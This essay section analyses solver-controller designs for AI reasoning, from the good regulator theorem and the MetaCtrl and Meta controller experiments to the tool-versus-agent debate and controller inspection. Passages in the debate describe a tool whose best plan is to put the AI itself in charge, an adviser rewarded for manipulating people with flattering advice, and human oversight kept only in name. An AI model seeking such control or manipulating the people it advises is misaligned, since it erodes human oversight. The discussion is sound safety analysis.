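The proof does not require the outcomes to be good. A controller that releases the answer when the solver is stuck and orders a pass when the solver is nearly done gets every answer wrong, but it also counts as optimal because its outcomes never vary.

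The function can also be constant. If another pass produced a right answer in both states, the rule "always order a pass" would be optimal. By the theorem's standard, a controller with that rule would be a model of the solver even though it never looks at the solver.

### Why the slogan claims too much

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those "unnecessarily complex", but their title omits this qualification. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. Modelling a system usually means reconstructing the values of its variables, and the theorem doesn't show that a regulator has to do that. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the 1970 paper has over 1,700 citations and that readers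 still dispute whether it shows what its title claims. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

The slogan also has counterexamples, since researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) accounts for them with a different theorem. An observer first decides which combined states of an agent and its environment count as good. For a thermostat, these might be all the states in which the room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if, starting from at least some good states, it and its environment always stay in good states. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about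 its environment, and that these beliefs change consistently as new input arrives.

Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may contain only trivial beliefs, such as "the room is somewhere in the good range", and another observer might attribute different ones. The proof also covers only deterministic systems, whereas a language model's output is usually partly random.

The original theorem still implies that the knowledge a controller needs grows with the number of different actions it can take. If the controller has only two actions, the function $h$ sorts the solver's states into at most two groups, and with four actions, at most four. But a controller that writes its own instructions may have to distinguish thousands of situations. The required knowledge is all about the solver's state, and the theorem doesn't require the controller to know who reads the answers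 or who can switch the system off.

This is only a minimum. A referee who can only say "accept" or "reject" still has to understand a proof to judge it. Likewise, a controller with two actions may need a lot of knowledge to tell which group a state belongs to, and it may also know many things it doesn't need.

Memory can raise the minimum that a controller must know. Wentworth showed that an information bottleneck can force an optimal regulator of minimal size to build a real internal model of the system. If a controller has to summarise a long run before it knows which decisions the summary will serve, it can't just store one action for each state.

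### MetaCtrl and its four actions

MetaCtrl, the trained controller that Wen and colleagues described in September 2026, is a language model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its solver is a larger reasoning model with frozen weights. When the solver pauses at the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the problem and the reasoning so far, then chooses from very few actions.

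| Action | What the controller adds to the solver's text |
|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing |
| Fast-think | A request for only the essential steps, without repetition |
| Skip-think | A request to reach the answer with as little reasoning as possible |
| Stop-think | A statement that the reasoning is sufficient, with a request to conclude |

The controller can't pass on any part of a solution, because it outputs only the name of an action and engineers wrote the added sentences in advance. Even after stop-think, the solver writes the conclusion.

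Wen and colleagues trained it on 7,500 mathematics problems. They ran the pair eight times on each problem and gave every run a single reward. The reward depends on the joint trajectory, meaning the solver's reasoning together with the controller's choices:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\dfrac{L_{\max} - L}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is right} \\[2ex] -1 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

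Here $L$ is the number of tokens (pieces of words) that the solver produced, and $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct runs on that problem. If three correct runs take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong answer scores −1 even if it takes only 500 tokens. Training then makes the controller more likely to repeat its choices from runs that scored above the average for that problem, while the solver stays unchanged.

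So the controller learns to pursue a result that only the pair can produce, which makes it easier for critics to describe the pair as pursuing right answers in few tokens. The controller's tokens don't count towards $L$. This hardly matters while it writes one line per decision, but the reward would not penalize a controller that could deliberate at length for doing so. Wen and colleagues do, however, include these tokens when they report lengths.

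The reward also sets the price of thinking, which the running example fixed at 0.05 per pass. Suppose that stopping at 0.60 gives the shortest correct runs and stopping at 0.75 gives the longest. The expected rewards are

$$0.60 \times 1.5 - 0.40 = 0.50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 = 0.50$$

so MetaCtrl's reward is indifferent to a pass that the running example's controller values at +0.10. If engineers doubled the bonus for short runs from 0.5 to 1, stopping at 0.60 would earn 0.80 and would clearly win. Wen and colleagues tried this doubling. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.0%, which is worse than the solver's 85.2% without a controller.

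With the original reward, MetaCtrl shortened the output of every solver considerably.

| Solver | Used in training? | Average accuracy | Length of output | Benchmarks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | up 4.7 points | 53.3% shorter | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | up 2.9 points | 50.3% shorter | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | no | 62.1%, against 62.3% without a controller | 45.6% shorter | 4 |

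The 32B solver's flat result comes from one small benchmark. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem, while it rose slightly on the other three benchmarks. The 7B solver's gain of 6.7 points on AIME is only two problems, so the evidence for shorter output is much stronger than the evidence for any small change in accuracy. Wen and colleagues also took baseline results from earlier papers, whose settings they matched, instead of rerunning every comparison.

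These results support the claim that a part outside the solver can do useful monitoring, but they give weaker support to the claim that this part can be far smaller than the solver. MetaCtrl has 4 billion parameters, more than half as many as the 7B solver but only an eighth as many as the 32B one. When Wen and colleagues started from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the controller saved less text on every benchmark. Its accuracy matched the larger controller's on MATH-500, but on AIME it was 41.3%, compared with 56.7% for the larger one.

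A much larger controller isn't necessarily better either. Wen and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, as the controller, without training it for the task. With it, the 7B solver's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 7.6 points lower than with MetaCtrl, and lower than with no controller. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training, and training had a large effect. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model chose to continue 0.6% of the time before training and 77.2% of the time afterwards.

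### What transfer shows about MetaCtrl's self-model

MetaCtrl worked on solvers it hadn't been trained with, so it can't depend heavily on detailed facts about how the 7B solver behaves, such as "this solver repairs 45% of its mistakes on a second pass". It more likely learned what finished, repetitive or still useful reasoning looks like in general, and can get the rest from the text it is given.

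Of the four kinds of self-knowledge, MetaCtrl seems to rely mainly on knowledge of the current state, along with generic knowledge of ability. Its intervention rates fit this account, because they changed with the solver even though nobody updated the controller's weights to describe the new one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it intervened in 30.8% of its decisions with the 7B solver and 38.1% with Qwen3-14B. On AIME, the rates were 20.9% and 13.2%.

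The evidence for a very thin self-model is limited because the solvers Wen and colleagues tested are similar. Three of the five are smaller models trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and the other two belong to the same Qwen family as the controller. All five may write out their reasoning in a similar style, so a solver that reasoned in a private notation would be a harder test.

The smaller gains on unseen solvers also have two possible explanations. Stronger solvers may leave less to improve, or the controller may lack useful details about them. Engineers could distinguish these by training a separate controller for the 32B solver and comparing it with the transferred one. If the separate controller did better, the difference would show how much detailed knowledge of that solver helps.

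MetaCtrl also shows that a controller with few actions can still have a lot of knowledge. It was built from a general language model, which had already learned about much besides mathematics. Wen and colleagues also gave it a small piece of knowledge about the system's situation by stating in its instructions that it was controlling a frozen mathematical reasoner. The arithmetic of the running example doesn't need this knowledge, but they supplied it because explaining the job is an easy way to get a language model to do it.

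### Meta's controller writes its own account of the run

Setting the pace of one line of reasoning is a small job compared with directing a project that may take a thousand calls to a language model. The controller that Dahal and colleagues at Meta described on 30 September 2026 has to decide which earlier work to build on, which results to trust and when to start again. It works in repeated four-stage cycles.

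1. *Assess.* The controller reads newly finished work and rewrites its account of what the run has established and what remains.
2. *Propose.* It lists possible next steps, without being told how much of the budget is left.
3. *Evaluate.* It judges which proposal is worth its cost, given the remaining budget.
4. *Dispatch.* It writes instructions for one or more workers, which act as the solvers, and chooses which earlier results each should see. Alternatively, it stops and submits a stored answer.

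The controller may record that a proof looks sound except for one unverified step, then send the proof to a worker with a request to check that step. The worker receives the task, the instructions and the material the controller selected, but not the controller's record or deliberation.

This matches the proposed division of self-knowledge quite closely, but the controller isn't small. In each test, Dahal and colleagues used the same model, either GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, as both controller and worker. Withholding the deliberation from a worker also doesn't ensure that it lacks self-knowledge, since it may have learned about systems like itself in training. Workers that write code can read files that the controller didn't select and can change their environment, so the interface includes more than the written instructions.

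The controller also keeps a record of its own work. In two of the benchmarks, it reread each note it consulted at all an average of 4.4 to 9.8 times, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times for the workers' output. It therefore models its own earlier judgements and remaining budget, as well as its solvers. The controller in the running example needed no such memory.

Dahal and colleagues compared this design with *direct control*, which uses the same workers and also writes their instructions. Under direct control, the model reads the full history and chooses each action in a single call. The main test was ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks. In each, the system gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The system could make up to 1,200 model calls per task. The score is the average share of hidden tests the new program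 passes.

| Underlying model | Meta's controller | Direct control | Commercial coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.5% | 63.7% | 58.0% (Codex) |
| Opus 4.8 | 67.2% | 65.3% | 65.5% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 46.9% | – |

On this and three other benchmarks, Meta's controller beat direct control in all twelve comparisons at the largest budget. Averaged over the three models, the gain was between 3.6 and 4.2 points on each benchmark. Dahal and colleagues caution that the individual differences may not all be statistically significant, and one benchmark has only 30 problems.

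The comparison with direct control measures the benefit of a more elaborate controller, not of a separate one, because both designs direct separate workers. The designs differ in their stages, summaries and access to memory, and Dahal and colleagues did not test these features separately. Part of the difference may also come from persistence. With GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after using about 18% of its allowance on ProgramBench, while Meta's design used most or all of its allowance with every model. But persistence alone isn't enough, since direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 to 768 calls as its allowance grew, and its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

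The elaborate controller can do worse than direct control when the compute budget is smaller. At 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with Meta's controller and 62.7% with direct control. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower with Meta's controller at that budget. The controller's calls count against the same budget as the workers' calls, unlike the controller's tokens in MetaCtrl's reward.

The running example shows why this can hurt. Suppose each of the controller's decisions costs 0.03. It makes one decision at 0.60 and another at 0.75, so it ends with

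$$0.75 - 0.05 - 2 \times 0.03 = 0.64$$

whereas the fixed rule "run one extra pass, then stop" gets 0.70 without deliberating. Deliberation is worth paying for only when it changes enough decisions for the better. It can also change them for the worse. On chess problems, Meta's controller did worse than direct control, and a preliminary look at the runs suggested that further checking sometimes unsettled answers that were already right.

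Dahal and colleagues provide good evidence that monitoring from outside can be more accurate than a solver's own judgement. They asked workers to rate their confidence in their answers and compared these ratings with the controller's verdicts. On a set of olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' ratings ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, counting ties as half, which is close to guessing. The controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other two models, and with GPT-5.5 it nearly disappeared on one benchmark.

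### Instructions that contain part of the solution

Meta's controller can write any instruction, and so can the one in *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Scoville, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Before the solver starts, a language model scores the problem from 0 to 5 on sixteen dimensions, such as logical reasoning, abstraction and quantitative reasoning. The system focuses on the four with the highest scores. In each round, it estimates how much of each demand remains, along with its uncertainty and the risk that the reasoning is contradictory or going in circles. The controller then writes the solver's next instruction in ordinary language.

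Scoville and colleagues give an example in which the controller tells the solver to replace $1/z$ with the conjugate of the complex number $z$ divided by 16. It then tells the solver to simplify the expression, extract the real part and find its maximum. The replacement is correct only if $|z| = 4$, since

$$\frac{1}{z} = \frac{\bar z}{|z|^2} = \frac{\bar z}{16}$$

so the controller has already used a fact about the problem and planned most of the solution. At that point it is doing object-level reasoning as well as managing it. The argument that a controller can know much less than the solver no longer applies, because this one needs much of the same mathematics. Wen and colleagues deliberately avoided such instructions so that their controller would stay out of the problem-solving.

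The method got the highest average score on each of three language models, about 9 points above step-by-step prompting. On GPT-5.4, it reached 71.8%, against 68.2% for step-by-step prompting and 69.4% for the best competing method. But little of the gain came from the sixteen demand scores. When Scoville and colleagues removed them and fixed the effort at its maximum, the averages fell by only 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 points. The version without scores still had the progress reports and the freely written instructions.

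An inspector would find a short list of scores much easier to read than a long exchange of instructions, but the scores contribute little to this system's performance. The experiment doesn't show how much the free-form instructions contribute, because Scoville and colleagues didn't replace them with a fixed menu.

### When the software around a model changes its score

Meta's design is a *harness*, the software that runs a model, supplies its input and manages its memory and tools. The ProgramBench results of Dahal and colleagues show how much a harness can matter. GPT-5.5 scored 13.5 points higher with Meta's harness than with Codex. Opus 4.8 scored only 1.7 points higher with Meta's harness than with Claude Code, so the size of the effect depends on the model too.

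The gap for GPT-5.5 is evidence that competence can belong to a model and its harness together, so anyone who wants to know what the system can do has to specify both. This favours the critics' view that examining the solver alone isn't enough.

The gap doesn't show that the controller's self-model produced the gain, because the two harnesses differ in many other ways. A harness needn't contain a self-model. It may only decide which earlier text stays in front of the model, and a fixed rule could do that without representing the model's ability, progress or situation. Similarly, a filing system can help a person solve problems without containing any information about them. The gap is therefore better evidence that the parts work as one system than that self-knowledge makes the system capable.

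### Whether performance favours controllers too rich to inspect

Evidence from single problems gives engineers little reason to want an elaborate controller. When Wen and colleagues added a fifth action, asking the solver to check its work, accuracy fell and the output got longer on all five benchmarks. A controller may not need to read the solver's reasoning either. The one in Ruffenach's *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models* (2026) acts on measurements of a small language model's internal uncertainty. It can let the model answer, make it think harder, call for supporting information or have it abstain. Ruffenach reports a favourable trade-off between quality and resource use, though only for predicting the next word in stories.

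Long projects seem to favour richer controllers. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, increasing the allowance from 400 to 1,200 calls raised Meta's design from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64%. Longer runs produce more partial results, so a controller that chooses among them has more situations to distinguish. The good regulator theorem would lead us to expect this if the best action depends on those differences. Meta's controller must also compress the run into an account that it carries from one cycle to the next. Wentworth's argument about bottlenecks gives a reason to expect a real model there, although nobody has shown that this controller is optimal or minimal.

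A richer controller isn't necessarily harder to inspect in every respect. On the longest olympiad runs with Opus 4.8, the history under direct control exceeded a million characters, while the account that Meta's controller carried forward ran to thousands or tens of thousands, which a person could read. But each decision also depends on stored results and on the controller's deliberation within the cycle, so the account only partly explains the choice. With MetaCtrl, by contrast, anyone can read a log of its four actions, but what determines its choice among them is spread over 4 billion parameters.

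None of these experiments shows that a narrow controller must fail on long projects. Dahal and colleagues compared two rich controllers, since direct control, which lost to Meta's controller, also writes its own instructions and chooses its workers' material. It would be more informative to train a controller on ProgramBench to choose from a short menu, such as starting over, repairing the best attempt, checking it or stopping, with engineers writing the instructions for each option in advance. If that controller scored close to 71.5%, engineers could keep the menu with little loss of performance. If it stayed near direct control's 63.7%, keeping the controller's choices narrow would mean accepting worse performance.

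## Whether commercial and technical pressure turns such systems into agents

A narrow controller can only order another pass or release an answer. Even if it does this well, it may disappoint the people who pay for it, because they usually want finished work and it leaves much of that work to them. The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which only compute or advise will lose out to systems that act.

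The essay partly answered Holden Karnofsky, who had expected advanced AI to work like Google Maps. Google Maps calculates a good route and shows it to the driver, who may ignore it. Karnofsky called such a system a *tool*. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out.

### People as the slowest part of the system

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If people take up a share $h$ of the time a job needs, and the machine's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

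$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

Suppose people spend half of a job's time checking the answer and acting on it. If the solver and controller become ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.05)). Speeding up the machine can never make the job more than twice as fast. Gwern uses the same proportion for high-frequency trading, where such a limit would cripple a firm.

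The incentive to remove the people also grows as the machine improves. At the start, removing them would have doubled the speed. After the tenfold improvement, the people take up 0.50 of the remaining 0.55, so removing them would make the job eleven times faster.

People can also make the answers worse. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

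The running example can show why this happens. Suppose a human reviewer corrects a third of the wrong answers but makes 5% of the right ones wrong. The reviewer raises the accuracy of a system that is right with probability 0.75 to about 0.80, but lowers the accuracy of a stronger system from 0.96 to about 0.93.

Dividing a system into solver and controller does little to relieve the pressure to turn it into an agent. The controller already works at machine speed, so removing it would bring little benefit. The benefit would come from letting the system carry out its answers, which engineers could do by adding a third action to the controller's existing two. The solver and controller would still be separate, but the controller would need information about how the answers affect the world to use that action well.

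Gwern acknowledges that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow the shift to agents. The argument is also weaker where speed matters little and mistakes can do serious harm, as in choosing a treatment for a rare disease.

### Choosing what to compute is already an action

Gwern's technical argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, even at tasks that seem to need only thought. A system learns and reasons more efficiently if it can choose its own computations, data and experiments.

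A program that chooses its own questions can need far fewer examples. For instance, a program may have to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes", and it can ask for the label of any point. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves the range, and ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth. With randomly chosen points, it would typically need a thousand labels or more. Gwern notes that well-chosen questions can reduce the number of examples on such problems from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error.

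One item on Gwern's list of useful actions is deciding how long to keep computing on a question. The controller makes this decision, so a solver with a controller already has some of what Gwern calls agency. The other items on the list involve much broader choices.

| What the system chooses | Gwern's example | Does a solver-controller pair do this? |
|---|---|---|
| How long to compute | Spending more steps on hard inputs | Yes, even in the running example |
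| What to store and look up | Networks with an external memory | Meta's controller does |
| Which examples to learn from | Asking for the most informative label | Not if engineers have frozen both parts |
| What to try out in an environment | A robot arm testing its grip | Meta's workers do when they run code |

Supporters of the design can therefore accept much of Gwern's technical argument. They put the useful choices about computation in a separate component. Those choices require knowledge of the solver's ability and current state, whereas experimenting on hospital patients requires knowing far more about the consequences. Gwern replies that there are many layers between an algorithm and its environment, with no hard boundary, and that a system can do more if it models and controls more of those layers. This explains why engineers may keep extending the controller's reach, but they could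 also stop at a particular layer.

A system can gain from taking actions that don't involve the outside world. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself and reached a superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions that had never come up in human games.

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent can match the best tool and may beat it. This holds for the best possible agent if it can learn when not to act. Real systems may not learn this. Wen and colleagues gave MetaCtrl a fifth action, which made its results worse on every benchmark. The proof also leaves out any harm the extra actions cause while the system is learning.

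A result from queueing theory in the same essay suggests that a few options may often be enough. If customers look at two queues and join the shorter one, rather than one at random, the longest delays fall dramatically. Comparing three or more queues adds much less. The benefit of choice therefore needn't keep growing with the number of options, though this doesn't prove that a controller with two actions is good enough for a month-long project.

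### When the best plan is to make an agent

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that even a system without goals could lead people to build an agent. Suppose people ask such a system for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the system itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the system into an agent that pursues that goal.

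This need not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into another system, or getting people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice. In the comments, a reader suggested telling the AI to complete a limited task and stop. Armstrong answered that even if a tool suggests a plan and stops, the plan can still turn it into an agent.

A hypothetical example shows what must be true for the argument to hold. A hospital asks a solver for the plan most likely to halve its waiting times, and the solver estimates the following chances of success.

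| Plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Staff follow a new fixed timetable | 0.60 |
| Staff ask the AI for a timetable every morning | 0.75 |
| The AI runs the timetable and contacts patients itself | 0.85 |

To rank the last plan highest, the solver needs to represent the AI and predict what the AI would do with more control. It doesn't have to want control or recognise the AI as itself. The world-model of Byrnes's oracle has no entry labelled "me", but it may include the AI project in Mexico. The oracle could therefore recommend putting the Mexican AI in charge of the timetable, just as it might recommend a new scanner.

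Strict self-ignorance is a better defence, since a solver that has no representation of this particular AI can't propose promoting it. But self-ignorance blocks only plans that mention the system itself, so the solver could still recommend that the hospital buy an AI agent from another company or have engineers build one.

Byrnes's way of asking questions in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* gives more protection, because he asks the system how people might plausibly solve a problem in the natural course of events instead of asking for the most effective plan. If people rarely give an AI control of a hospital, such a plan will seldom come up, even if it would work best. This protection weakens as companies start to use agents routinely, because a plausible scenario may then include one. His other suggestion, to ask only about people without access to AI oracles, would have to exclude agents too.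 In the hospital example, that exclusion leaves the fixed timetable, and the chance of success falls from 0.85 to 0.60.

Drexler discusses a related danger in chapter 25 of his 2019 report. If developers train an adviser to produce results, the training rewards it for manipulating people into taking its advice. He suggests scoring the advice on what would happen *if* people followed it. The table compares the two ways of scoring, using invented figures and a value of zero for advice people ignore.

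| Advice | Chance that people follow it | Value if they do | Score for results | Score if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Flattering | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Scoring advice by its results ranks the flattering advice higher because people are more likely to follow it. Drexler's score ranks the plain advice higher, and the adviser gains nothing by being persuasive. Armstrong's objection still stands, however, because the plan that puts the AI in charge of the hospital could be the best one if people followed it. To prevent that plan from winning, engineers have to exclude it or lower its score for the loss of human control.

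Armstrong said he could easily construct a toy case in which a tool's top plan was to become an agent, but he considered it an open question how far such cases apply to the real world. The controller in the running example would not choose a plan based on its predicted success, so the danger comes from the solver's recommendation and the people who might accept it.

### Someone else can add the agency

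A commenter on Byrnes's oracle post was pessimistic for a simpler reason. Agents are very useful, the commenter argued, so once a developer has built a powerful model of the whole world, someone will soon use it to build an agent. Even if the original developers kept their system harmless, their work would make the next system easier to build.

The solver-controller design is especially exposed to this objection, because engineers can replace the controller without changing the solver. Supporters value this for testing, but it also lets someone attach a controller with wider goals. MetaCtrl also worked on solvers it hadn't been trained with, which shows that adding a controller can take little extra work, at least for a modest controller. A company that releases its solver to the public can't ensure that users keep the original controller.

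Turning the solver into an agent could also end its self-ignorance. Byrnes wrote in a footnote that a self-unaware system which acted as an agent would immediately start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model. He expected this behaviour to be hard to predict, unless there was a trick he hadn't thought of. With an external controller, the self-model might stay outside the solver, but only if the solver never learns from the results of the controller's actions.

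### Whether competition rewards giving up control

Drexler denies that the pressure leads all the way to an autonomous agent with open-ended goals. In chapter 12 of his report, he argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. If a collection of services can do all of this, then in his view a self-modifying general agent adds risk without a compelling advantage.

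This claim is about incentives, and Drexler still thinks someone will probably build such an agent unless somebody actively prevents it. Many people want to, and advanced services would make it easier. He hopes that by then other AI systems would help people manage the danger. He and the pessimistic commenter nearly agree on this point.

In chapter 27 Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions when machines are faster or better, and like Gwern he uses financial trading as an example. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, involve higher stakes and have less clear standards of success. Drexler argues that if an AI can make an excellent decision, it can offer people several excellent options and let them choose. A strategy that people have chosen slowly can still include fast responses, as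 American nuclear strategy does.

Gwern's chess players are a problem for Drexler's argument, because they too chose among excellent options and made the results worse. But chess has a fixed goal, whereas a hospital may have to choose between shorter waiting times and longer appointments, which patients value differently. A person making that choice can supply information the system lacks about what people want. Drexler's argument is therefore stronger where people disagree about the goal than where they agree on it and only need the fastest way to reach it.

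The distinction between tactical and strategic decisions also applies to controllers. Whether to run another pass is a tactical decision that people would gain little by making themselves, whereas whether a hospital should change its policy is a strategic one. Long projects are harder to classify, because their thousands of tactical decisions may together commit an organisation to a strategy nobody chose. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority, but they could formally keep it and still have little time to examine each option.

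### Byrnes's case for stopping at oracles

Byrnes's reply to Gwern, *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), accepts that agents would have economic advantages but argues that this is a poor reason to abandon oracles. Byrnes reasons that however powerful a safe system becomes, somebody will be able to make a more powerful and less safe one. People will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and he proposes stopping at oracles, which would already be able to invent technology and help people think.

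Byrnes also thought that an agreement would be easier to keep at that point. A rogue employee might be able to make a company's safe agent dangerous just by removing the step where it asks permission before acting. Turning an oracle into an agent should take more work, though he admitted that it probably wouldn't be very hard. The oracle also allows a simple rule, that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen. An outside auditor has some chance of checking this, whereas a rule about how much impact an agent may have would be vague and hard to enforce.

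Byrnes assumed for this argument that researchers already knew how to make oracles that answer honestly. He also suggested that people could ask a safe oracle how to build a better one. The oracle could then contribute to its own improvement, with people making the changes, which would reduce some of the disadvantage Gwern described.

Byrnes's critics doubted that the rule would achieve much, since people might remain involved in name only and approve whatever appeared on the screen. One commenter described a company that gains an advantage from each upgrade to its AI and, when regulators object to the next one, insists that the system is still narrow and therefore exempt. Byrnes conceded that his argument was moot if no such agreement was possible. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

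The running example would comply with the rule because the pair only releases an answer. Meta's controller would violate it when its workers run code. The rule applies whether or not a system is divided into parts, so an undivided program that only displayed text would also comply. Byrnes's coordination argument is therefore a good reason to restrict what the composite can do, but not a reason to prefer a separate controller.

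### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Companies have begun to adopt agents, as Gwern expected, but unevenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. It defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can autonomously plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. *Scaling* means going beyond experiments and pilot projects.

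| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has over $1 billion in revenue and is scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| Employer is smaller and is scaling agents | 21% | 22% |

Both percentages are shares of respondents from employers of that size. Most of the growth at large companies came from those that already had agents. The share only experimenting fell from 25% to 16%, while the share with no agents fell from 30% to 27%. Large companies seem to be trying agents and then expanding their use, which supports Gwern's argument more than a rise in experiments would.

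Across companies of all sizes, 47% of respondents said their employer was scaling chatbots throughout the organisation, compared with about 20% for agents. Agents had not displaced tools by the middle of 2026, and the essay gives no date by which they should have.

The effect on earnings is less clear. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's operating profit to AI, compared with 39% in the previous year's survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). The share barely changed while large companies' use of agents rose. But the 37% covers all uses of AI and effects of any size, so it can't show how much agents earned, or whether companies with agents did better than companies with chatbots.

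A larger survey, of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, also found little effect on output. According to Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA*, which cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. Agents were not yet common for much of that time, so the result is better evidence about AI in general than about agents.

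Amdahl's law is one explanation for the gap between adoption and profit. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but faster work by one person saves a company little if the next person in the process takes as long as before. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6% of respondents whose companies gained most were more likely to report redesigned workflows. The survey can't establish that the redesign caused the gains. If redesign did cause them, companies would have a reason to remove more of the human steps, which is the pressure Gwern described.

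Drexler's chapters also fit these results fairly well. Companies most often scale agents in information technology, knowledge management and software engineering, where they can assign bounded tasks. Half of the respondents said AI helped them make better decisions, which is compatible with people keeping the final choice. The survey doesn't show who made those decisions, and nothing in it suggests that companies are buying the self-modifying general agents that Drexler thought had little extra value.

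Costs may slow the shift to agents. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and poor risk controls. About 20% of respondents in the McKinsey survey said operating costs had already limited their use of AI.

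Commercial pressure can favour both narrow and broad controllers. A company that pays for every token has a reason to buy a component that stops the solver when another pass isn't worth its price, and MetaCtrl roughly halved the length of several solvers' output. The same company may want coding agents that write and run software without waiting for staff, which requires a broader controller because directing such an agent involves much more than deciding when to stop. Among respondents from large companies, 31% already report scaling coding agents.

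## What inspecting the controller can and cannot establish

Companies will want to check these systems before giving them wider powers, and supporters of the divided design say the controller is the part to check. Inspectors can examine the controller's policy, the interface it uses to influence the solver, or the behaviour of the two together. They can prove a lot about a small policy and a narrow interface, but much less about how the controller and solver behave together.

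### A policy that fits on one page

Suppose a controller receives one of five estimates of the chance that the current answer is right, and one of four budget levels. Its policy then has 20 rows, one for each combination, as the grid below shows. The grid assumes that at an estimate of 0.75, the next pass would add only 0.03 but the next two together would add 0.15, as in an earlier variant of the running example.

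| Chance that the answer is right | No passes left | One left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | release | continue | continue | continue |
| 0.60 | release | continue | continue | continue |
| 0.75 | release | release | continue | continue |
| 0.85 | release | release | release | release |
| 0.96 | release | release | release | continue |

A person can check every entry in a few minutes and will find that the last one is wrong. At 0.96, further passes can add at most 0.04 in total, and even the first carries a penalty of 0.05, so the controller should release the answer however many passes it has left. Random tests could miss this mistake if the solver rarely reached 0.96 with three passes left.

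An inspector can find that mistake by arithmetic alone, but confirming the entry for 0.75 with two passes left also requires knowing that two more passes really would raise the solver's chance to 0.90. If a neural network supplies the estimates, the inspector also has to trust that network, which is more complicated than the part of the controller they have read.

### What researchers can recover from a larger controller

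MetaCtrl reads the solver's text, so nobody can list all the inputs it could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The log shows which actions MetaCtrl took but not why, so inspectors have to look inside its network of 4 billion parameters.

One current method is *circuit tracing*. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the network, which expresses their activity as a small number of features, many of which people can interpret. For a single input, they then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, which is about the size of MetaCtrl, and used human experts to work out the final circuit from each graph.

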